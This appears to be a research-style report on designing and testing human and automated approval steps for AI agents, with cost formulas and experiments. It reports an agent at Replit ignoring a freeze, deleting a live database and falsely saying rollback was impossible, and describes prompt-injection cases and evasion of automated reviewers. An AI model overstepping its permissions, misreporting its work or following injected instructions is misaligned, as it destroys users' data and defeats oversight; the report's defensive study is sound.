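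Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built *Cordon*, a system that checks the whole task before releasing anything. In their example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable, but together they could leak the key. Cordon makes the agent's changes in a copy, keeps outgoing messages in an outbox, and traces which information went into each message.

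In the researchers' test, Cordon stopped all 45 harmful workflows, while methods based on existing defences stopped 14. The researchers built the workflows and their own versions of the competing defences, so the gap may be smaller in practice. Cordon could also undo local changes in a few thousandths of a second. Once it releases a message, though, it can only record what happened and help people compensate for it.

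The end of a task is a good place for human approval because the person can see all the pending changes and messages together. However, a long task may produce more than anyone will read.

### Compensating for what has already happened

Some actions have to take effect immediately. For example, an agent can't hold a hotel reservation in an outbox, because someone else might take the room. Designers can instead plan a compensating action for each step. If a later step fails, the software carries these out in reverse order, cancelling the car, then the hotel, then the flight. *POLAR* (2026) traces this method to a 1987 database paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem and describes several recent agent systems that use it.

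The compensating action can fail too, or leave something behind, such as a cancellation fee. In a deliberately harsh test, Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of an agent's tool calls fail at random in simulated retail tasks. With compensation alone, at most 7% of tasks finished without duplicates or leftover changes. With Atomix, which also retries failed calls and tracks which effects are final, 17 of 30 tasks did. Restoring a saved state and retrying succeeded on 16 of 30, despite its poor results with emails.

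Few research systems offer any kind of rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found it in only 27 of 435 works, and methods for reversing effects on the outside world were even rarer.

### Withholding permission to destroy

A company can also let an agent work without giving it the power to cause permanent loss. The sales manager's agent could have permission to move customer records to the 30-day holding table, but not to empty the table. The database would enforce this limit, so even a deletion hidden inside a script would fail.

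Somebody else then has to empty the table, and they may do so without checking it first. The limit also fails if the agent can find a more powerful login, such as an administrator's password saved in a file. The company still has to know which permissions could cause permanent loss in order to decide which ones to withhold.

### Showing whether an action is reversible

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests. 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete anything, even though a deletion does little harm when there is a good backup.

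Salerno and colleagues suggest showing in the prompt how to roll an action back, and adding a stronger warning or a second confirmation for actions that are hard or impossible to reverse. The deletion prompt might read "Deletes 4,200 records. You can restore them until 4 January", and the email prompt "Sends 4,200 messages. You cannot recall them". The researchers did not test whether such prompts improve decisions.

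A wrong label could be worse than none, because people will presumably review an action less carefully when they read that it is reversible. Many tools use a common standard called MCP, which lets developers declare that a tool only reads data or that it may destroy something. Waghmare and Sufi compared these declarations with their own classes and found differences for 118 of 481 tools. For 20 tools, relying on the declaration would have skipped an approval that their classes required. Their classes may be wrong too, so a company should test that it can restore the data before labeling an action reversible.

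### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 an agent made by the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Most known details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. He had told the agent to show him every change and wait for permission, and had declared a freeze on changes. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent found a database that appeared empty and ran the command "npm run db:push" without asking. Fortune (2025) reported that this wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

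Lemkin had asked for an approval step only in his instructions to the model, and no software enforced it. In posts quoted in AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he complained that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze.

An enforced approval prompt might have stopped the deletion, because Lemkin could have refused any command during a freeze without understanding it. On an ordinary day, he would have been less likely to stop it, because the command looks routine. The database software company Prisma warns that commands of this kind delete any data that no longer fits the structure described in the code. The prompt would also have had to show which database the command would change. Replit used the same database for previews, testing and the live app, and SaaStr says it hadn't realised this.

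Neon, which supplied Replit's databases, typically kept up to seven days of changes, so Replit could return a database to an earlier state. But the agent told Lemkin that this was impossible, and at first he believed it. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's guide, a rollback included database changes. The rollback worked when Lemkin tried it. If he had trusted the agent for another week or so, the history might have expired. Even with the data restored, he lost about 100 hours of work, heise reports.

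With separate permissions, the agent would have damaged only a test database, even if it had ignored its instructions and Lemkin had approved the command. SaaStr called the agent's direct access to live data the biggest issue, and Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate test and live databases.

Replit's documentation now says that the agent can't modify the live database and can read only a copy of it. Changes the agent makes to the test database's structure still reach the live database when the user publishes the app. Before applying them, Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a temporary copy for testing, and waits for the user's approval. The user therefore makes one decision, knowing which changes could remove data, instead of approving each command as the agent works.

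Users can still misunderstand what they have restored. By default, Replit's rollback feature restores earlier code but leaves the database unchanged, and users must restore the live database separately. Someone who rolls back the app after a mistake may think the data is safe and miss the time limit for recovering it.

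## How to design an approval step and test it

A company should decide what its approval step is for before copying a design such as Replit's, because each of the four jobs needs different software and a different test.

| Job | What to build | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Catch bad actions | A prompt that shows the reason to refuse, if there is one | Plant harmful-looking requests that cannot run, and count the refusals |
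| Slow the agent down | A software cap on actions per hour | Let the agent make a mistake in a copy of the system, and measure the damage before someone stops it |
| Make someone answerable | A named approver with time, knowledge and the power to refuse | Ask approvers to explain a random sample of decisions |
| Hold back what can't be undone | A holding area that needs approval only for release | Try to release something without approval, and practise restoring deleted data |

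For the speed test, *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recommends comparing how quickly an agent can do harm, at its fastest, with how long an alert and a stop command take to work. If the agent can do harm in four seconds and the alert and stop take thirty, a person watching a live feed would be too late to prevent it. The software would have to pause the agent before the action.

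Catching bad actions is the hardest part of an approval step to design for, because it depends on the reviewer's judgement when they answer. The designer can choose which actions go to the reviewer, when to send them, what the reviewer sees, and how to test the step.

### When a prompt pays for itself

Every prompt takes up somebody's time, and some refusals stop useful work. Let *b* be the base rate, *c* the catch rate, *H* the cost of a harmful action, *T* the cost of the time spent on one review, *f* the false rejection rate and *R* the cost of one false rejection. On average, a prompt prevents *b* × *c* × *H* of harm, so it pays for itself when

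*b* × *c* × *H* > *T* + (1 − *b*) × *f* × *R*.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer catches 13.6% of those, as Anthropic's testers did. Each review takes 15 seconds of a developer's time, which costs about 42 cents at $100 an hour. The reviewer also refuses 3% of harmless requests, and each refusal costs $5 in lost work, adding 15 cents per request. The total cost is about 57 cents per request.

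If a harmful action would cost $10,000, each prompt prevents $1.36 of harm on average and is worth having. If it would cost $1,000, each prompt prevents only 14 cents of harm, for a net loss of 43 cents. The prompt breaks even when the harmful action would cost about $4,200.

Only the catch rate in this example comes from an experiment. The base rate matters just as much, and a company may not know its own. If a harmful action costs $10,000, the prompt breaks even when about one request in 2,400 is harmful. A company that can't tell whether its rate is one in 500 or one in 5,000 can't tell whether the prompt is worthwhile. It could estimate the rate by dividing the harmful actions in its incident records by total actions, but this would miss any harm that nobody noticed.

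The harm in the formula is what remains after any repair, so it makes sense to add backups and holding areas before deciding which actions need human approval.

Even an inattentive reviewer is worth having when a harmful action would be very costly. If the harm is $1 million, the same 13.6% catch rate prevents $136 of harm per prompt. A ten-minute review would cost about $17, so the company can afford a much more careful review than a 15-second glance.

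The formula treats each prompt separately, but low-value prompts also make people less attentive to important ones or lead them to turn prompts off. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause approval fatigue deliberately. If an agent sends a burst of requests, it may be safer for the software to stop the agent than to keep asking.

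Users may not be the best people to sort the actions. Most of the standing rules that Yan's participants wrote were "ask" rules, so the participants still had to make those decisions one at a time.

### Letting an automated reviewer take routine decisions

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three tiers, according to Anthropic's announcement of the feature. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run immediately, as do actions covered by a user's narrow "allow" rules. The agent can also edit files inside the project without review, because developers can inspect and reverse those edits later. Everything else goes to the automated reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

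The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve something. It also doesn't see the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. But without this information, if an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or made it up.

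Auto mode has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside the company, weakening security, using untrusted code or credentials, and interfering with shared systems. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code project). The user may have meant only the local copies, but the agent prepared to delete the ones on the shared server, which auto mode would block.

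Each action first gets a quick yes-or-no check, which errs towards blocking. If that check flags the action, the model reasons more carefully before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
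| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test doesn't include overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. The user knows what they meant, so it makes sense to ask them. A prompt could quote the request and ask whether it included overwriting the history.

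After repeated blocks, the software returns to manual approval, or ends the session if the agent is running without an interface for asking a person.

By 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions that other programs start still begin in manual mode.

### What is left for people

People have much more reason to read carefully if they review only the actions that an automated reviewer has blocked. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is harmful. Given the error rates for both stages, the automated reviewer would block about 48 of every 10,000 actions, and about 8 of those would be harmful. About one in six of the actions a person reviewed would then be harmful, instead of one in 1,000. But if people can overrule the blocks with one click, they may undo most of the protection.

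By contrast, a person who reviews the actions that the automated reviewer has allowed may catch few of the dangerous ones. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the automated reviewer let through 116 dangerous commands (11%), and people caught 6 of them. At those rates, with the other inputs to the break-even formula unchanged, a second review by a person pays for itself only if a harmful action would cost at least about $100,000.

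Few commands could do that much damage, but some changes to a live database could. Anthropic also advises that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and it acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully.

Some users already divide the work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) gives two examples from Anthropic's business customers. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both exceptions cover actions that are hard or impossible to undo. These are a vendor's success stories, so they show what satisfied customers do but not how well it works.

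OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. The agent runs in a sandbox, and a separate model reviews only its requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the result with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the automated reviewer, which refused 7. The agent found a safer alternative for 4 of those and stopped to ask the user about the other 3. With manual approval, users would have had to answer all 720 requests.

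The two companies give their reviewers different information. According to the *Auto-review* documentation, OpenAI's reviewer usually sees the agent's updates and the results of earlier actions, and can look up missing facts. It might therefore find out where "job abc123" came from, but it also reads text that a confused agent or an attacker may have written.

The companies also handle a user's objection to a block differently. A Claude Code user can switch to another mode, which changes how the software treats every later action. A Codex user can approve a single retry of one refused action, which the reviewer checks again and may still refuse. Codex's approach makes it harder for one hurried click to allow other actions.

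Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. If the staff were right every time, Auto-review's false rejection rate was 0.9%. It refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. These figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's because the companies used different tests.

The evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs tested both products. Hidden instructions succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 19.03% of attempts when the agent had full access and in 5.83% with Auto-review. The difference reflects the combined effect of the sandbox and the reviewer. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

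Automated reviewers also have blind spots that more testing on ordinary mistakes won't reveal. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. OpenAI therefore presents Auto-review as an addition to sandboxes and monitoring, not a substitute for them.

When an automated reviewer blocks too many harmless actions, OpenAI advises companies to fix the sandbox before loosening the reviewer. For example, they could give the agent a folder for temporary files or allow one exact test command. Allowing every command that begins with "python" would also reduce the number of reviews, but it would let the agent run almost anything.

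People may see very little of what agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and that people read about 50 of them. This is monitoring after the fact rather than approval, but an approval system that relies on an automated filter has the same weakness, because even careful reviewers can't catch what the filter doesn't show them.

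### Approving plans or single actions

With plan approval, a person makes one decision instead of dozens, and users reject plans far more often than single commands. Reviewing whole plans can also help a person spot unnecessary disclosure of data. For example, an agent writing a report could analyse approved records on the company's own computers, or retrieve a larger set of records and send them to an outside service. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) uses this example to show that every permission in the second plan may be necessary for that plan, even though the first plan would do the job with less disclosure. A person comparing the two plans could choose the safer one, but would see only a series of reasonable requests if they approved one action at a time.

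But a plausible plan can mislead people. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Some participants could change the plan, the individual steps or both. Their involvement helped when the agent's plan or its execution was flawed, but it did not help them judge which results to trust. In some tasks, their changes made the plan worse. The agent used an older model, so its error rates are out of date, but current agents presumably write more convincing plans.

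Plan approval also misses errors in the exact arguments of later actions, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes. The plan may also change if the agent hits an error, finds new information or hands part of the job to another agent. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that the task can grow this way even when a check accepts every individual action. An approved plan can also go out of date. If the manager approves a list of accounts for deletion on Monday and the company signs a new support contract on Tuesday, deleting those accounts may no longer be safe.

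A company can't expect users to notice every departure from a plan. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users rated different ways agents fail to follow a user's wishes, and they considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions about described scenarios, not a test of what people notice, but they give a company little reason to rely on users watching the agent work.

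The software could instead enforce the limits of the approved plan. If the manager approves a plan to tidy the customer table, the agent would get permission to change up to 5,000 rows of that table, but not to send email. Anything further would need a new approval. These limits would still allow a change that uses a wrong condition and affects 4,200 rows, so the manager would also review the pending changes before they become permanent.

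A long task may need checks before the end. If each step has a 2% chance of going wrong, a 30-step task contains at least one mistake 45% of the time. When the user checks only at the end, a mistake in the third step can spoil the following 27. Checking every ten steps limits how much work the agent has to repeat, but interrupts the user two more times.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for timing these checks to minimise the expected total time for a task, including the time needed to confirm progress, find an error, correct it and redo the later steps. When 48 people supervised error-prone agents, tasks took 13.54% less time with the model's timing than with a single check at the end, and 39 of them preferred the model's timing.

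The savings would be smaller with today's agents. Zhou and colleagues cite agents that completed only about 30% of multi-step tasks, and the more often an agent makes mistakes, the more checks are worth the interruption. The model also minimises time rather than harm. A check just before an irreversible action can be worthwhile even if it slows the task.

### What the prompt should show

An approval prompt has to give the person reviewing an action a way to recognise the danger. Hossain and colleagues use the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoices into report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the filename looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals that the file contains raw invoices.

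Hossain and colleagues tested four prompts on 80 volunteers, 20 per prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, six of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. The first, plain prompt briefly described the action, and the second added the action's exact arguments. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but connected them in a statement of consequences, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows".

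| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| With exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| With instructions and history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| With a statement of consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of the last change, adding the statement of consequences, is less certain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 requests with each of the last two prompts.

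The best prompt took twice as long as the plain one, and people using it refused more legitimate requests. If time and false rejections cost the same as before and one request in 1,000 is harmful, the best prompt costs about 76 cents more per request and raises the share of harmful requests caught by about 31 percentage points. The extra information is therefore worth the money if a harmful action would cost more than about $2,500. If a harmful action would cost less, the review already loses money, and a better prompt would increase the loss.

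As with other laboratory results, those catch rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday work. If the better prompt raised the catch rate by only ten percentage points at work, the threshold would rise to about $7,600.

The statement of consequences came from software that records where each file's contents originated. When Hossain and colleagues let this software block actions without a human reviewer, harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 of 120 runs with one small model and from 58 to 7 with another. With each model, the agents completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks. A company that can detect violations this reliably may as well block them. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people the cases that the software lacks the information to decide, and telling them what is missing.

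Software that the agent cannot alter must generate the whole approval prompt from the actual call. A clear statement of consequences may persuade people even when it is wrong. Hossain and colleagues therefore let reviewers open the evidence behind each statement, and they recommend testing whether people notice deliberately false statements.

### Planting test cases

A company can measure how often its reviewers catch harmful requests by planting test requests that look harmful but cannot run. Suppose the sales manager is asked to approve deleting 900 accounts, and the details on the screen show that 40 of them have live support contracts. The software created this request and will discard it whatever the manager answers. It records the answer, then shows a message explaining that this was a test and pointing out the 40 contracts. The agent never receives the request, so an approval can't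 affect its later actions.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends such tests for financial agents that depend on human approval. If people approve everything as a formality, the agent is in practice more independent than company policy states. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* suggests also planting requests with ambiguous scope and measuring the reviewers' workload along with their answers.

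Airports have used planted cases for years. In a system called threat image projection, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the security officer reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted. If it was, the officer checks the bag again without the added image. Airports typically do this for 1% to 4% of bags. EU rules require extra training for officers whose results fall below a threshold.

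In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. Officers who detected more of these images were also more likely to catch people the airport had sent through with real prohibited items. Detection of planted images was therefore a useful measure, even though officers knew the system was monitoring them.

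Officers' scores reached a reliability of 0.7 after about 100 images each, meaning that 70% of the variation between scores reflected real differences in ability. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if the results have consequences for an individual, which their formula implies would take about 170 images. An airport can show an officer that many in a few months, but a manager who reviews 20 requests a week would need years to see that many planted requests. Companies should therefore use planted requests to judge their prompts and teams rather than to rank individual approvers.

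To estimate a team's catch rate, let *n* be the number of planted cases. For a 95% margin of error of ten percentage points,

*n* = 1.96² × *c* × (1 − *c*) / 0.10².

The number of test cases needed is highest, at about 96, when the catch rate is 50%. If the true rate is 13.6%, about 45 are enough. A company that doesn't know its catch rate should plan for 96. It should spread them over many reviewers, because several answers from one inattentive person provide less information than answers from several people.

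Comparing two prompts takes many more cases. A company would need nearly 400 planted cases per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 45% and 55%. Hossain and colleagues had 120 harmful requests per prompt, which helps explain why the benefit of their last version remains uncertain.

The company also needs to know the false rejection rate. It could have an expert examine a sample of the team's ordinary refusals and judge how many were mistaken.

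Planted cases can also make people more attentive. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a T among L-like shapes, with a T in only 10% of the real trials. Adding 50 trials with a known T and immediate feedback made students better at finding the real ones without noticeably increasing false alarms. But when there were two kinds of target, the improvement depended on how often the planted trials contained each kind. A company that plants only dangerous deletions may therefore make reviewers better at catching deletions but no better at catching emails to the wrong person.

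Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. Buser and colleagues cite *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), which found that officers considered about a third of the planted images at one airport unrealistic. A planted agent request should fit the task in progress and use real file and table names. Otherwise, a high catch rate may only show that reviewers can spot a test.

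In *Stop Pressing 1*, a poster at the 2026 security conference DEF CON 34, Sabri proposes making approvers type a plain-language prediction of what the agent is about to do before they can approve it. Software would compare the prediction with what the action does, rather than with the agent's description. To test this, Sabri would plant cases such as altered arguments, hidden side effects and misleading summaries, and count both catches and false alarms on honest requests.

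This should reveal people who haven't understood the action, but someone can predict an action correctly and still misjudge it. The sales manager could correctly predict "delete customers with no orders since 2022" and still forget the support contracts. Typing a prediction for every request would also take a lot of time, and other attempts to make people think before accepting an AI's advice have had mixed results. Sabri's abstract describes the experiment without giving results, so for now the method suits occasional tests better than daily use.

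Approval rates and response times are easy to collect but are poor measures of review quality, because careful and careless reviewers can have nearly the same approval rate, and slower responses aren't necessarily better. In the four-prompt experiment, people took longer to respond to the chronological log than to the statement of consequences, but they approved more of the unsafe requests when shown the log.

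A company should also run planted cases through its automated reviewer, and doing so takes up none of its human reviewers' time. Checking a sample of real approvals is a slow way to find the automated reviewer's mistakes. If one in 1,000 approved actions is harmful, someone who reads 300 approved actions has about a 74% chance of finding no harmful ones.

### Redesigning one workflow

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a week, and a person has to approve each one. The company replaces this with a sandbox, an automated reviewer, and a few careful reviews of high-stakes actions. The comparison depends on these assumptions:

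- **Harmful actions (invented):** 10 of the 10,000 are harmful.
- **Old reviews (partly measured):** Each takes 15 seconds, which is invented. People catch 13.6% of harmful actions, as in Anthropic's experiment. They refuse 3% of harmless ones, which assumes that Claude Code users' overall refusal rate applies to harmless requests.
- **Sorting (partly measured):** As in OpenAI's example, 9,280 actions stay in the sandbox and 720 leave it. Of those 720, the company sends 20 high-stakes actions to a person, such as live database changes and mass emails. The figure of 20 is invented.
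- **Location of the harm (invented):** Two harmful actions are inside the sandbox, five are among the 700 that go to the automated reviewer, and three are among the 20 high-stakes ones.
- **Automated reviewer (measured elsewhere):** It blocks 83% of harmful actions and 0.4% of harmless ones, as in Anthropic's tests. Users cannot overrule it during the task.
- **New human reviews (partly measured):** People catch half of the harmful high-stakes actions. This is invented, and deliberately lower than the 76% that people caught with the best prompt in the four-prompt experiment. They refuse 14% of the harmless ones, as people did with that prompt.
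- **Time for the new reviews (invented):** People spend five minutes on each of the 20 high-stakes actions and on each of four planted cases. They also spend six minutes on each of ten plans, and an hour a week reading the blocked actions and correcting the rules. The estimate assumes that reviewing plans catches no harmful actions.

| Per week | Approve every action | Redesigned workflow |
|---|---|---|
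| Hours people spend | 42 | 4 |
| Harmful actions caught, out of 10 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 300 | 5 |

The automated reviewer makes about 4.2 of the 5.7 catches, and people make the other 1.5. On average, the old workflow would catch only about 0.4 of the three high-stakes harmful actions. Neither total includes damage that someone repairs afterwards, which might be possible for the two harmful actions inside the sandbox.

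The redesigned workflow would still catch more harmful actions than before under some pessimistic assumptions. It would catch 4 if the automated reviewer caught only half of the harmful actions it checked, and about 4.6 if people caught only 13.6% of the harmful high-stakes actions. But if eight of the ten harmful actions were inside the sandbox, with one each in the other two groups, it would catch about 1.3, slightly fewer than before. The company would still save 38 hours a week, but its safety would depend on whether the sandbox contained the damage and whether the backups worked.

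The table leaves out the cost of building the new workflow. At $100 an hour, saving 38 hours a week would repay a $50,000 project in about 13 weeks.

Of the assumptions the company can readily test, the least certain is that reviewers catch half of the harmful high-stakes actions. Estimating the real rate to within ten percentage points would require 96 planted cases, which would take 24 weeks at four a week. Planting 12 a week at first would shorten this to eight weeks but add 40 minutes of reviewing each week.
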